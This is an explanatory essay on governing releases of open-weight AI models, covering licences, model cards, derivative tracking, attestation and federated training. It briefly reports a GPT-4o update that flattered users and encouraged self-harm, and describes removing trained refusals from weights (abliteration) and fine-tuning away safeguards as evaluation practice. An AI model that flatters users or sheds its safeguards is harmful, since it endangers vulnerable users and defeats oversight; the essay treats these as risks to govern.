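# Release governance for federated, on-device and hybrid open-weight AI systems

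## How a release through a public repository is controlled

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has the file can run the model on their own machines and change it. Developers of such models mostly keep the training data and code to themselves (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*), which is why the field separates "open-weight" from "open-source". They usually publish on Hugging Face, a public website that hosts model files much as GitHub hosts software. It had 2,142,823 public model repositories in October 2025, according to *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

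Release governance covers the decisions, documents and technical measures by which a developer tries to control who gets a model, in what form, and for which uses. Most of it developed around repository releases, in which a developer uploads a finished weight file and strangers download it. Models also reach people by other routes. Several organisations may train one together without pooling their data (a federated system), a manufacturer may ship one inside a phone (an on-device model), or a company may publish weights that work fully only with its own servers (a hybrid system). Whether a control carries over to these systems depends on how it works in a repository release.

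### Weights, checkpoints and derivatives

Training produces a series of identifiable saved versions, called checkpoints. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents the release of Apertus 1.5, a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion weights from a project led by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. The team published nine repositories, which contain the two final models and a checkpoint from each earlier stage of training. On a set of requests, most of which only resemble harmful ones, the smaller model refused 3.6% after its first round of instruction training and 81.5% after the later alignment stages. A test result therefore applies only to the checkpoint that was tested, and someone could easily download a different one by mistake because the file names are almost the same.

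Publication also starts a second series, made up of derivatives, that the developer does not control. People make derivatives by fine-tuning a model (training it further to change its behaviour), merging it with another, compressing it by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantization), or adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only with its base model. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, models with continued pretraining for 16% and quantized ones for 4%, while 7% of downloads go to models at least two derivations away from an original.

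A company that keeps a model on its own servers can surround it with safeguards, meaning any measures to stop harmful use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why little of this protection lasts after a download. A user who has the file can trivially switch off a filter that runs beside the model. Refusals trained into the weights last longer, but fine-tuning can undo them. With enough data and effort, it can undo any safeguard, so a developer can at most make the work onerous. The developer also cannot take the file back. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI reverted its servers to the previous version. It has no such option for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. A developer therefore has to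 do most of what it can about a repository release before the upload or in the texts that accompany it.

### From the decision to publish to the first derivatives

No common industry standard defines when a model is fit to publish, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, so each developer sets its own. The Apertus team can block a release if its tests find a single risk that is both likely and severe. It ran public benchmarks first. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the released 8-billion-parameter model complied with 1.3% of direct requests and 31.5% of human-written jailbreaks.

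Those figures describe a model with its refusals intact, but a determined misuser would run one without them. So the team also removed the refusals from the weights of each release candidate, a procedure called abliteration. Its own staff and outside evaluators used these versions to judge how much real help the model could give with, for instance, chemical and biological weapons or child sexual abuse. Xu, Turki and colleagues say that the public is protected mainly because the models are not capable enough to be of much use to an attacker, and only secondarily by trained refusals. That main defence gets weaker with each more capable release. The team keeps the criteria of the manual test private because they could help an attacker, so outsiders can more easily learn that the test took place than what would make a model fail it. The team offers the review report on request.

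Staged release widens access in steps, with a decision before each step. Casper and colleagues value it because the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. A month before publication, the Apertus team gave the weights to 15 organisations, represented by about 50 engineers and experts, mainly to check whether the models were ready for deployment. These testers found faults that internal testing had missed. In one, a wrong setting let the 70-billion-parameter model keep generating text after it requested an outside tool, so it invented the tool's answer. The team corrected this before release. Such an error is easy to fix when 15 recipients have the weights, but almost impossible when 15,000 do. The stage was still not fully reversible, because 15 outside organisations had already had access to the weights.

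With a gated download, the platform provides the file only after the user meets some condition. For Apertus 1.5, the gate records the user's agreement to the acceptable use policy (the developer's list of forbidden or restricted uses) and gives the team a way to send updates to deployers. The gate applies once, to the person who downloads the file from the platform, and not to anyone who gets a copy from that person.

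Three documents accompany the model weights. The model card describes the model and how it was made and tested. On Hugging Face, it is a text file with a machine-readable header. The acceptable use policy sets out what people should not do with the model, and the licence grants legal permission to use, change and pass on the weights.

Derivatives appeared immediately because the pre-release testers had already made some. Their work led to quantized versions and community builds for several software frameworks. One company compressed the 70-billion-parameter model to 49 GiB, small enough to fit on a single large graphics card. It also found that storing one part of the smaller model in 4-bit form made the model output invalid numbers, so a compressed copy needs its own tests.

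The platform tracks derivatives largely through what their makers declare. A model card can name the parent model in a metadata field. If that field is empty, an auditor has to infer the parent from links in the text or characteristic file name endings. As a last resort, the platform can remove or delist a model. Removal makes a model much harder to find, but Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. Taking down a parent model also does not by itself affect its derivatives, because they sit in separate repositories under other people's accounts.

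### Information, norms and law

Chae and colleagues sort the accompanying texts into three layers. Model cards provide information, acceptable use policies set norms, and licences carry legal force. They object that developers and policymakers group all three together as "transparency", although a model card cannot forbid anything and an acceptable use policy is binding only if the law makes it enforceable.

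To see how the layers look in practice, they examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They found a model card for 498, safety-specific fields for 376, an acceptable use policy for 106 and an explicit licence for 425. They also searched the cards for safety keywords in twelve categories, drawn from a risk profile for generative AI by NIST, the US standards institute. A card counted towards a category if it contained at least one of that category's keywords. Information security was the most common category, with 288 models, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers with 256 and harmful bias with 183.

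These counts may be unreliable because some of the keywords are too broad. The list for chemical and biological dangers includes every word that begins with "capabilit", and the list for information security includes "capabilities", so a card that mentions strong reasoning capabilities counts towards both. This may help explain why these two categories lead the table. "Environment" counts towards environmental impact even if the card means a software environment, and "synthetic" counts towards obscene and abusive content. A keyword count also cannot distinguish a one-line warning from a described test with a result, or show whether the card's claims are true. If the figure of 376 rests on the same keywords, as the survey's design suggests, it is probably too high.

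The figure of 106, by contrast, depends on a counting rule that lowers it. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the models' cards nor their licences refer to it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, or 96 models, and counting the policy for all of them would raise the total to 202. The exclusion is defensible, since users can hardly be said to have notice of a policy that a model's card and licence don't mention.

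On the study's closer reading, safety sections tend to warn that a model may produce harmful content without stating what the developer tested, how, or under what pressure the safeguards failed. Cards rarely disclose whether a model was trained on another model's output, so later developers cannot tell where its refusal behavior came from. Meta's and Google's cards contain many safety terms and Qwen's contain few, but the number of downloads explains less than 1% of the variation in these terms. That regression uses the same noisy keyword counts, but it gives no evidence that users favor models with thorough cards.

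### Why a permissive licence leaves little room for a use policy

Of the 106 models with a policy, 89 have it built into a custom licence, as with Meta's Llama. The other 17 are Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy. The Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are a family of custom licences written for this purpose, and they let people use and modify a model on condition that they follow a list of behavioural restrictions. Most of the 500 popular models have no such restrictions, and 61.4% have permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under the MIT licence.

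A permissive licence lets recipients do almost anything with a work if they preserve some notices. Section 2 of Apache 2.0 gives every recipient a perpetual and irrevocable right to reproduce, modify, sublicense and distribute the work. Section 4 requires redistributors to pass on the licence, mark changes and keep the attribution notices. None of these conditions limits what the work is used for, and Chae and colleagues read them as exhaustive. On that reading, a separate document that prohibits, say, surveillance adds a condition to a permission the user already holds without it, and the permission often prevails. This reading fits the wider open-source tradition, because the Open Source Initiative's definition forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour.

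The paper concedes that Apache 2.0 does not expressly prohibit use restrictions. It also cites Section 9 for the point that nobody needs to accept the licence, but that section, reprinted in the paper's appendix, deals with offering warranties and support. The argument therefore has to depend on Sections 2 and 4. The argument from those sections is reasonable, though the paper cites no ruling on a conflict between Apache 2.0 and a use policy.

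A second weakness of a policy outside the licence is that its prohibitions bind only people who have consented to them or done something the law treats as consent. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. An open-source licence works as a one-sided grant, so it needs no agreement from the user. However, the legal basis of the licences themselves is also uncertain, because copyright requires a human author and may not cover weights at all.

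Apertus 1.5 combines an Apache 2.0 licence with an acceptable use policy, so it has the conflict that Chae and colleagues describe. The gated download partly resolves this conflict, because everyone who uses it has seen the policy and agreed to it, but it does not help with anyone who receives the weights second-hand with an Apache licence attached. Xu, Turki and colleagues seem wise not to claim that their release documents are legally sufficient.

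Chae and colleagues propose a rewritten Apache licence as the remedy. It refers to models and outputs instead of works, puts the notices in the model card, and attaches a use policy as an exhibit (they borrow Meta's policy for Llama 4). The licensor can end the permission after a material breach. Redistributors must pass on the licence, so they would pass on the policy too.

That assumes redistributors do pass on the licence. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked the easiest version of this duty by searching the repositories of 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences for the licence text. The text was missing from 95.8% of them, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications built on models that had both, just 5.75% kept the notice. If developers so often omit a standard text that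 is easy to include, a longer licence with prohibitions is unlikely to be passed on more reliably through good will alone.

### Whether restrictions survive in derivatives

Xu, Ye and colleagues measured how far licence restrictions carry over from a model to its descendants. They reconstructed 1,033,781 links between parent models and their derivatives from their two million repositories. They then selected the 1,916 models that head a family and have ethical-use restrictions in their licences, and traced the 133,812 descendants within ten steps. They used a rule-based classifier to detect such restrictions in each licence. In a test on 200 licence texts labelled by a person and a language model, 96% of the licences it flagged contained the restrictions, and it flagged 91% of all those that did.

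The share of descendants with a visible restriction halves every 1.31 steps, so about a fifth of the starting share remains after three. This happens because fine-tuning, merging and quantization carry a model's capabilities forward in the weights, but the weights don't contain the licence. A restriction therefore reaches the next generation only if the next developer writes it down again.

A missing restriction need not mean a breach. Often nobody can tell. The authors therefore also calculated an auditable share for each distance *h* from the original:

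D(h) = 1 − (UM + UA)

UM is the proportion of models whose own licence evidence is missing, and UA is the proportion whose evidence is ambiguous, for example because a merge combined a restricted parent with an unrestricted one. D is 1 at the original model by construction. It falls to 0.38 after one step, is around 0.5 between steps two and four, and drops to 0.26 at step six and 0.09 at step seven. The paper sets a threshold of 0.20 and calls the point where D falls below it the governance horizon, which here is step seven.

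The name overstates the reach. After a single step, public evidence is insufficient to make a determination for 62% of models, and most derivatives are within the first few steps. D also counts every model for which the evidence allows a determination, including those classed as inconsistent, so a high value would not show that anyone had complied with the restriction.

Two related studies found the same drift using other methods. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models, reports that over successive generations of derived models, licences move from restrictive and commercial terms towards permissive ones, while model cards get shorter and are more often labelled as automatically generated. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined software that uses the models and found that 35.5% of the transitions from model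 to application dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms. Some of these changes break the original licence. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement.

Licence terms persist better in ordinary software. Xu, Ye and colleagues ran a comparison on PyPI, the main archive of Python packages, starting from packages under a strict licence that requires derived works to keep the same terms. Average strictness fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then levelled off between 0.30 and 0.42. Software packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, and those references can still be inspected several steps down. The comparison is loose because it measures the strictness of licences rather than the presence of ethical restrictions, but it suggests that openness alone does not explain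 why restrictions are lost.

The paper also simulates a Hugging Face policy under which a model with no stated licence inherits its terms from its ancestors. Below 50% enforcement, the horizon did not move, because many families have no ancestor with stated terms. Requiring every developer to declare a licence worked better, moving the horizon to 8.5 steps on average at 50% enforcement and to 19.8 at 75%. Part of that gain comes from counting a model with nothing to inherit as restricted by default, which completes the record but does not recover what the original developer wanted.

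These findings cover only public evidence, and a legal duty does not lapse just because a derivative's model card omits it. The audit also excluded repositories with restricted access, which may well include gated releases like Apertus 1.5, so it provides little evidence on whether gating the original model improves practice among its derivatives.

### The safety card, its assumptions and the objections

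For the information layer, Chae and colleagues propose a template called a safety card. It records where a model came from, which other models shaped it, who or what supplied the feedback in its alignment training, and how it behaved under realistic misuse attempts such as role-play or gradual escalation. Benchmark scores are optional. Each card applies only to one release and checkpoint, and whoever fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace it.

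The template rests on four stated assumptions:

- no central party controls access to the model or monitors its use;
- others may fine-tune the model and pass it on;
- the model goes through several rounds of modification and re-release;
- documentation gets lost or goes out of date along the way.

These are realistic for a repository release, and the audits of derivatives support the last one in particular. The template does not cover closed models, because a provider who runs the model on its own servers can enforce its policy by technical means.

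Chae and colleagues anticipate several objections, including that mandatory disclosures such as privacy notices burden those who write them, crowd out more useful information and often leave readers no better informed. They reply that these failures involve consumers, whereas model cards are for technically capable developers, and that weak voluntary documentation invites heavier regulation. They accept that a template should not overwhelm its readers, but their own has nine numbered parts and dozens of boxes. Although a large company can fill it in, a lone developer of a fine-tuned model probably will not.

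Another objection is that developers write their own cards and have every reason to make themselves look good. The reply is that selective disclosure is harder to keep up when the card, policy and licence have to agree, and that outside audits and checks by the platform can help. The audits and checks are the stronger part of this reply, because one developer writes all three documents and can make them agree without making them true.

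Chae and colleagues concede the most on enforcement, admitting that violations are hard to detect, that licensors and infringers are in different jurisdictions, and that suing is expensive. Instead of litigation, they propose friction at the point of download, community reports, reputational rewards such as safety badges, and removal of repeat offenders by the platform. Nobody has yet shown that any of these measures reduces misuse, and the paper lists this as an open problem. The measures also depend on a public site where people download, comment and complain. Chae and colleagues designed the framework for models distributed through repositories, and they write that it may need adaptation for federated learning systems, on-device models and hybrids of open weights with proprietary infrastructure.

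## First task: find out what each control needs in order to work

Chae and colleagues do not say which parts of their framework would have to change for federated, on-device or hybrid systems. A control fails in a new setting when it depends on something that the setting lacks. It therefore helps to identify what each control depends on before asking whether, for example, a model card is useful for a model that runs on a laptop.

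### List who holds what at each stage

The first step is to record who holds each of four assets at every stage of the model's life, from training through testing and distribution to use and updates. The assets are the weights, the training data, the update channel (the means of getting a new version to people who have an old one) and the usage logs (records of what people asked the model and what it answered). A party holds an asset if it can read or change that asset without anyone else's permission.

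In an ordinary repository release, the developer holds the weights and the training data. After the upload, the platform and every downloader hold the weights too. The developer's only remaining update channels are a new upload and perhaps a list of contacts, and each downloader decides whether to switch. Any usage logs are on the downloaders' own machines.

The list should record what each party can do, whatever the party calls itself. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, reports on a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with GitHub in April 2024. It assigns fifteen safety measures to the kinds of company that could carry them out, and notes that companies in different positions can have similar powers. For example, a hosting platform that runs a model for its visitors can monitor use much as an app developer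 can. But the platform cannot monitor copies that people have downloaded, so it needs two entries in the list.

Someone who has the weights may still be unable to use them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which is whether people can use it in practice. Access depends on resources such as hardware and money, on technical usability (skills and interfaces), and on utility, for example whether the model handles the user's language. Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, but running it even in a reduced 8-bit form took at least eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $200,000 in early 2025. By contrast, a model with 8 billion weights, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, ran on a personal computer.

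The high cost of running a model is a weak safeguard because people can rent the hardware and prices change. Still, the distinction between holding the weights and being able to run them matters here, because a preinstalled model with a chat window reaches people who would never have set one up themselves. Solaiman and colleagues note that easy interfaces also help malicious users with few technical skills. The list should therefore record which holders of the weights can run them.

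### Five conditions

The next step is to ask what must be true for each control to work. The five conditions below come from a new analysis and are not an established standard. They complement the assumptions behind the safety card, which mostly describe what a repository release lacks.

- Fixed file: there is one finished version that someone can test and describe, and users receive that version.
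- Readable training data: the party that releases the model can inspect the data it learned from.
- Download step: a person asks for the model, and someone can show that person terms or refuse the request.
- Public copies: people who modify the model publish the results where others can find them.
- Developer in between: requests pass through a system that the developer controls on their way to the model.

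A typical repository release has a fixed file, readable training data and a download step. Only some modified copies are public, since nobody has to publish one, and no developer operates between the model and its users. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI largely works around the lack of a developer in that position. According to *Beyond the Binary*, it encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users, because monitoring is so difficult afterwards.

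In the table, "needs" means the control stops working without the condition, and "helps" means the control is weaker without it. The entries are judgements, and a reader could reasonably dispute some of those marked "helps".

| Control | Fixed file | Readable training data | Download step | Public copies | Developer in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering harmful training data | – | needs | – | – | – |
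| Tests before release | needs | helps | – | – | – |
| Model card | needs | helps | helps | – | – |
| Use policy accepted at a gate | – | – | needs | – | helps |
| Licence terms for derivatives | – | – | – | helps | – |
| Staged release | helps | – | needs | – | helps |
| Tracking of derivatives | helps | – | – | needs | – |
| Removal from the platform | – | – | needs | helps | – |
| Filters and usage monitoring | – | – | – | – | needs |
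| Recall of a faulty version | helps | – | – | – | needs |

For recall, a controlled update channel can serve as the developer in between, even if users' requests never leave their machines.

### Two rows in full: the gate and the tracking of derivatives

A use policy outside the licence needs some form of notice and agreement, which the gate is meant to obtain. To request a gated model on Hugging Face, a person must log in and use a browser. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes the equivalent gate for datasets, where users accept the terms and share their contact details, and the owner can download a report of the access requests. The report shows who asked for the data but not how they used it.

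After that first acceptance, software can do the downloading. Hugging Face (2026) announced in June that automated build jobs can read any gated repository to which the user already has access. For Dell servers, it also offers software packages that fetch the weights at startup, using an access token from the customer. These downloads are legitimate because someone accepted the terms, but that person may be an engineer who has since left the company, and the people who now run the model may never have seen the policy. The control therefore needs a download step with a person present.

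The "helps" in the last column refers to enforcement. Srikumar and colleagues observe that platforms enforce their policies through user logins, which gives them more power over people who upload models than over people who download them. A developer positioned between the user and the model could notice a breach and cut off the user.

Tracking derivatives relies largely on what their makers declare, so it covers only published models. *modelDNA* (2026) describes these declarations as unverified and cites an earlier finding that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

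Automated tracing often depends on the same declarations. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined a test in which a program has to name the parents of 2,055 derived models, mostly fine-tuned ones. The test's designers had removed the metadata headers from the model cards but left the text below them. A simple program that listed the model names in this text, in order of appearance, put the right parent first in 54.2% of cases. A trained method that used the network of links between models did so in 44.2%. The simple program would fail if a developer left the parent's name out of the card.

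The tool in *modelDNA* avoids this weakness by comparing samples of the weights. It assigns each pair of models to one of eight classes, with a probability. When the evidence is weak, it tends to give no verdict, because its designers consider a false accusation worse than failing to detect a related model. A fixed parent file gives an auditor something to compare a copy against, but the auditor still needs access to the copy to examine its text or weights.

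### Four ways to restore a missing condition

A contract can replace the download step when the releaser knows the recipients by name. It can also require them to report modified copies, keep logs and admit auditors. A signed contract proves that a particular organisation accepted its terms, but to know whether the organisation follows them, the releaser has to trust its reports or pay for audits. The contract also does not bind an outsider who obtains a leaked copy.

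Attestation is cryptographic evidence from a machine about which software it is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out a general design for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. A protected part of the machine computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. It then signs the hash with a secret key. In simplified form, the evidence is

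E = Sign_K(h(software), n)

where *K* is the key, *h* is the hash function and *n* is an unpredictable number that the checking party has just sent. A verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the value for the approved software. Another party, such as a company's server, then uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. The number *n* prevents the machine from passing off an old answer as a new one.

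This proves that an approved version was in place at about the time of the check, but the machine's state could change immediately afterwards. A matching hash also does not show that the approved model is safe. The verifier has to trust the hardware maker, which vouches for the key, and whoever supplied the approved hash. Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible, so a machine in a locked server room deserves more trust than one in a stranger's home.

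Attestation can also cover tests and training. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs these computations inside a protected area of a processor, which signs a statement tying the result to the model and the data. A developer could prove a test score, or a property of its training data, without handing over the data. This partly makes up for the releaser's inability to read the data, but only for properties that someone thought to check in advance.

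Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need to trust the chip maker, but Duddu and colleagues consider them too slow. One earlier system took 72 seconds to make a single pass over 262,144 records for logistic regression, which is far simpler than a neural network. Their own design relies on the chip maker, and on an outside certifier for facts that no computation can establish, such as where a dataset came from.

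A controlled update channel lets one party decide which version other machines should run. In one arrangement described by Birkholz and colleagues, a management server requests an attestation from a device, compares it with its current policy, and then installs, updates or removes software. This can restore a fixed file across many machines and make recall possible. The server's records prove only that it sent a version, so a later attestation is needed to show that the device runs it. The channel cannot reach a device that stays offline or a copy that someone has moved elsewhere. Users also have to trust the channel's operator, who could send a faulty version to everyone at once.

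Hosting puts the developer back between the user and the model. The developer can then identify users, limit their requests and block them at any time, as Solaiman and colleagues point out. The host can directly observe everything that passes through its servers, but not what copies running elsewhere do. Users have to trust the host with their data, and the host can change the model without notice. To address this last problem, Duddu and colleagues propose an "inference card", a signed record that links an answer to a specific request and model.

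### Three invented cases

Three invented cases illustrate the tasks that follow.

In the hospital case, twenty hospitals jointly fine-tune an open-weight model with 8 billion weights to summarise patient records. The records never leave the hospitals. In each round, every hospital trains its own copy and sends its weight changes to a coordinator, a university institute, which averages them and returns a new model. The coordinator uses secure aggregation, which lets it see the sum of the changes but no single hospital's contribution. The hospitals may later publish the final model.

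In the laptop case, a manufacturer compresses another developer's open-weight model by quantization and installs this derivative on ten million laptops as a writing assistant that works offline.

In the hosted-filter case, a developer publishes its model's weights on Hugging Face and sells two services that run on its own servers. One is a filter that checks requests and answers, and the other is a set of tools for searching the web and running code. Customers can use the services or run the weights alone.

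The list of holders for the three cases looks like this:

| Asset | Hospital case | Laptop case | Hosted-filter case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | the coordinator and all twenty hospitals, from the first round | the manufacturer and ten million laptop owners | the developer, the platform and anyone who downloads them |
| Training data | each hospital has its own records; the base model's developer has the rest | the base model's developer | the developer |
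| Update channel | the coordinator | the manufacturer, though owners can postpone updates | the developer for the services; each downloader for its own copy |
| Usage logs | each hospital | individual laptops, if they keep any | the developer for its services; downloaders for everything else |

### Two borderline systems

Some systems fit more than one setting. Suppose a phone app downloads its model from a public repository when it first starts. The app's developer has received a repository release, but for the user it is an on-device system, because the user has not asked for a model and may not know that there is one. Any terms meant for users therefore have to appear in the app.

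The app's code also determines whether the fixed-file condition holds. If the app requests one exact version, every user gets the file the app's developer tested. If it requests the latest version, a new upload by someone else can change the model before the developer has tested it. Removing the model from the repository would stop new installations but would not delete the copies already on phones.

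A system is harder to classify when the model arrives on the device encrypted. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer whose server releases the decryption key only after the device has passed attestation. The customer has the file but cannot read the weights. Casper and colleagues do not count models locked to particular hardware as open-weight in the traditional sense, because users cannot run them independently, and the same reasoning applies here.

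Which controls work depends on how often the device needs the key. If the device must get the key every time it starts, the manufacturer can refuse to provide it and so keeps some of a host's power. For control purposes, the system then belongs with the hybrids, although its weights are not open. If the device gets the key once and keeps it, the manufacturer loses that power after the first start, and the system belongs with the on-device models.

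## Federated training: decide when the model counts as released and who approves it

In a repository release, one organisation finishes and tests a model before deciding whether to upload it. In federated training, the participants need working copies of the model to train it, so they have the weights long before anyone can test the final version. The main release decision therefore has to come before training starts, and it has to include an agreement on what participants may do with their copies.

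### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging is the usual method for training one model on data that stays with its owners. In the hospital case, a round has four steps:

1. The coordinator sends the current weights to all twenty hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patient records for a set number of steps.
3. Each hospital sends back the change in its weights.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, with more influence for hospitals that have more records, and adds the result to the current weights. This gives the model for the next round.

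All hospitals start the round from the same weights, so averaging the changes has the same effect as averaging the weights themselves:

w_new = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n₂₀/n)·w₂₀

Here *w₁* stands for the first hospital's weights after its local training, *n₁* for the number of records it trained on, and *n* for the total number of records.

Suppose five large hospitals have 24,000 records each and fifteen smaller ones have 8,000 each, for a total of 240,000. Weighted by record count, each large hospital contributes 10% of the average and each small one about 3.3%. If one model parameter starts the round at 0.50 and rises to 0.58 at every large hospital and 0.54 at every small one, its new value is 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.56, because each group holds half of the records. A plain average over the twenty hospitals would give 0.55. With secure aggregation, each hospital multiplies its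 change by its record count before sending it, so the coordinator needs only the sum.

### What participants hold after each round

The hospital model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive. If training lasts 30 rounds, the coordinator sends 30 versions to each of 20 hospitals, or 600 copies in total. Each hospital needs most versions only until the next one arrives, but the method doesn't make hospitals delete the old ones.

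Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, observe that each participant in federated averaging, the ordinary design, has to hold and train the whole model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) explains that every worker also has the complete set of weights in data parallelism, the related technique that most training over the internet uses.

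*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes this process at a larger scale. Up to twenty participants per round trained a model with 72 billion weights on their own machines. They trained for 20 minutes, exchanged compressed updates for about 70 seconds, and all ended up with the same new model. Each round had 30 training steps and the run went past step 110,000, so it produced over 3,600 versions. Participants already had these versions, and the team also published some intermediate checkpoints under an Apache licence, so withholding the final checkpoint could hardly have kept the model private.

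Training among a few known institutions, as in the hospital case, is often called cross-silo training. Cross-device training uses the same kind of averaging across thousands or millions of phones, for example to improve a keyboard's word suggestions. One company usually writes the app, coordinates the rounds and decides about release, so one party is still responsible. However, it cannot negotiate with each phone's owner, who may not know the phone is training a model. The company therefore has to build its rules about old checkpoints into the app, which can delete those checkpoints automatically. It should approve the first round as it would approve putting a model on that many devices.

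### Release to participants and release to the public

A practical rule is to count a model as released to a participant once that participant has weights it can run or copy without anyone's permission. By this rule, the hospital model is released to twenty organisations after the first round, and to the public if one of them uploads it. A consortium with strict contracts might reasonably reserve the word "release" for the public upload, but it would then have no recorded approval for up to 600 copies.

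The approver can know more in advance when training starts from an existing model. The hospitals fine-tune a model that is already public, so they can test it before the first round and concentrate on what training might change, such as whether the new model repeats text from patient records or loses some of its trained refusals. Covenant-72B was trained from scratch. In such a run, early checkpoints can do very little and late ones almost as much as the final model, so approval before the first round has to rely on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

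A gated download does little here because the hospitals' software fetches each new version automatically, so the hospitals have to accept the terms when they join the study. A gate can still work as usual if the consortium later publishes the model.

Staged release also fits the early part of federated training poorly. It normally starts by giving a small group a nearly finished, tested model, whereas federated training starts by giving all the participants the least tested versions at once. These may be less safe than the final model, as the early Apertus checkpoints were. The model can still be tested before a decision is made to release it beyond the twenty hospitals.

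In a repository release, one person can sign for the developer and thereby decide whether the file goes out. In the hospital case, 21 organisations could each upload a working model. The coordinator's signature makes one version official but does not stop a hospital from publishing its own copy. If a copy leaks, the file will not show where it came from either, because every hospital received identical weights. (Which of these organisations the law treats as the model's provider is a separate matter.)

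### Designs in which nobody receives the whole model

Participants can also train a model together while each holds only part of it. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run organised by the company Pluralis Research, which trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines. The system split the model into seven consecutive stages, and each machine held one. Separate programs passed the data from stage to stage. The run was 63% as efficient as a comparable one on data-centre chips.

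Pluralis could presumably assemble the whole model, because its services saved checkpoints of the run, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. Their claim does hold for the contributors, who could join only the middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, so the contributors would have lacked those even if they had pooled everything they held. For release purposes, it is an advantage that one party can assemble the model. Someone has to do so before anyone can use it, and that party can test the model first and take responsibility for the decision to release it.

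The design would not suit the hospitals, because it sends each batch of training text to whichever machine runs the first stage, so patient records would leave the hospital. BlockTrain, which Toth and Oprisa propose for their company Spheroid Labs, might suit them better, since each worker trains one block of the model independently. The results so far come from small tests. Six workers on a single computer reached a prediction error of 1.385 on a standard text collection, against about 1.32 for ordinary training. In a test with three machines on the public internet, the error was still 1.811. Until such designs mature, a consortium with private data should assume that every participant will have the whole model.

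### Approval before the first round, and limits on who may join

There is no finished model to approve at the start, so the consortium has to approve a plan. The plan should name the base model, the hospitals, the kinds of records, the maximum number of rounds and the test results that would halt training. Any change to these should require new approval.

Health research already requires approvals of this kind, but training software seldom enforces them. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found only about 5% of healthcare federated learning studies involved real-world deployment. In the team's own earlier review, 87 of 89 methods did not authenticate the participating machines. If a hospital's ethics approval expires during a study, a system without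 these checks lets it keep contributing, which may invalidate the results.

Their platform, FLA³, checks the approvals while training runs. The coordinator's server permits a request only if three conditions hold:

permit = (study approval is current) AND (hospital's membership is current) AND (hospital's role allows the action)

A participant hospital may train and evaluate the model, while an observer may only evaluate it. The server applies this rule when a hospital's machine registers, when it joins a study and before every round. The server refuses the request if any information is missing. It can also sign its record of each decision, which makes later tampering detectable.

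The team has built the platform but tested only parts of it. All 47 test requests got the expected decision, including 19 designed to evade the rules with missing or malformed information. Five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia have installed the software. When the paper appeared in March 2026, they had not yet trained a model together because live training still needed approvals.

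The training results come from a simulation with data from 35,315 people at 25 blood donation centres. A small neural network learned to detect iron deficiency from routine blood counts. With federated training, its average score was 0.872, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Pooling all the data gave the same score, while training at each centre alone gave 0.845. This is good evidence that federated training works on such data, but it is not good evidence of how well the approval checks would work during months of live training or with a language model of 8 billion weights.

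The rule also has limits that matter for release. If a hospital's approval lapses before round 12, the server can exclude it from that round, but the hospital keeps the versions from rounds 1 to 11. An observer that evaluates the model on its own records also needs the weights, so its role restricts what it may contribute but not what it may hold. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people write the policies by hand and can make mistakes, and that the platform does not check whether an approved participant sends harmful updates.

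### Rules for checkpoints, tests between rounds and the power to stop

A participant agreement has to cover the copies that access control cannot reach. It could let each hospital keep the current version and the previous one as a backup, and require it to delete everything older. There would then be 40 permitted copies at any time instead of as many as 600. The agreement should also forbid passing weights to outsiders, including software suppliers, and state whether a hospital may use an intermediate version on real patients. It also needs a rule for hospitals that leave.

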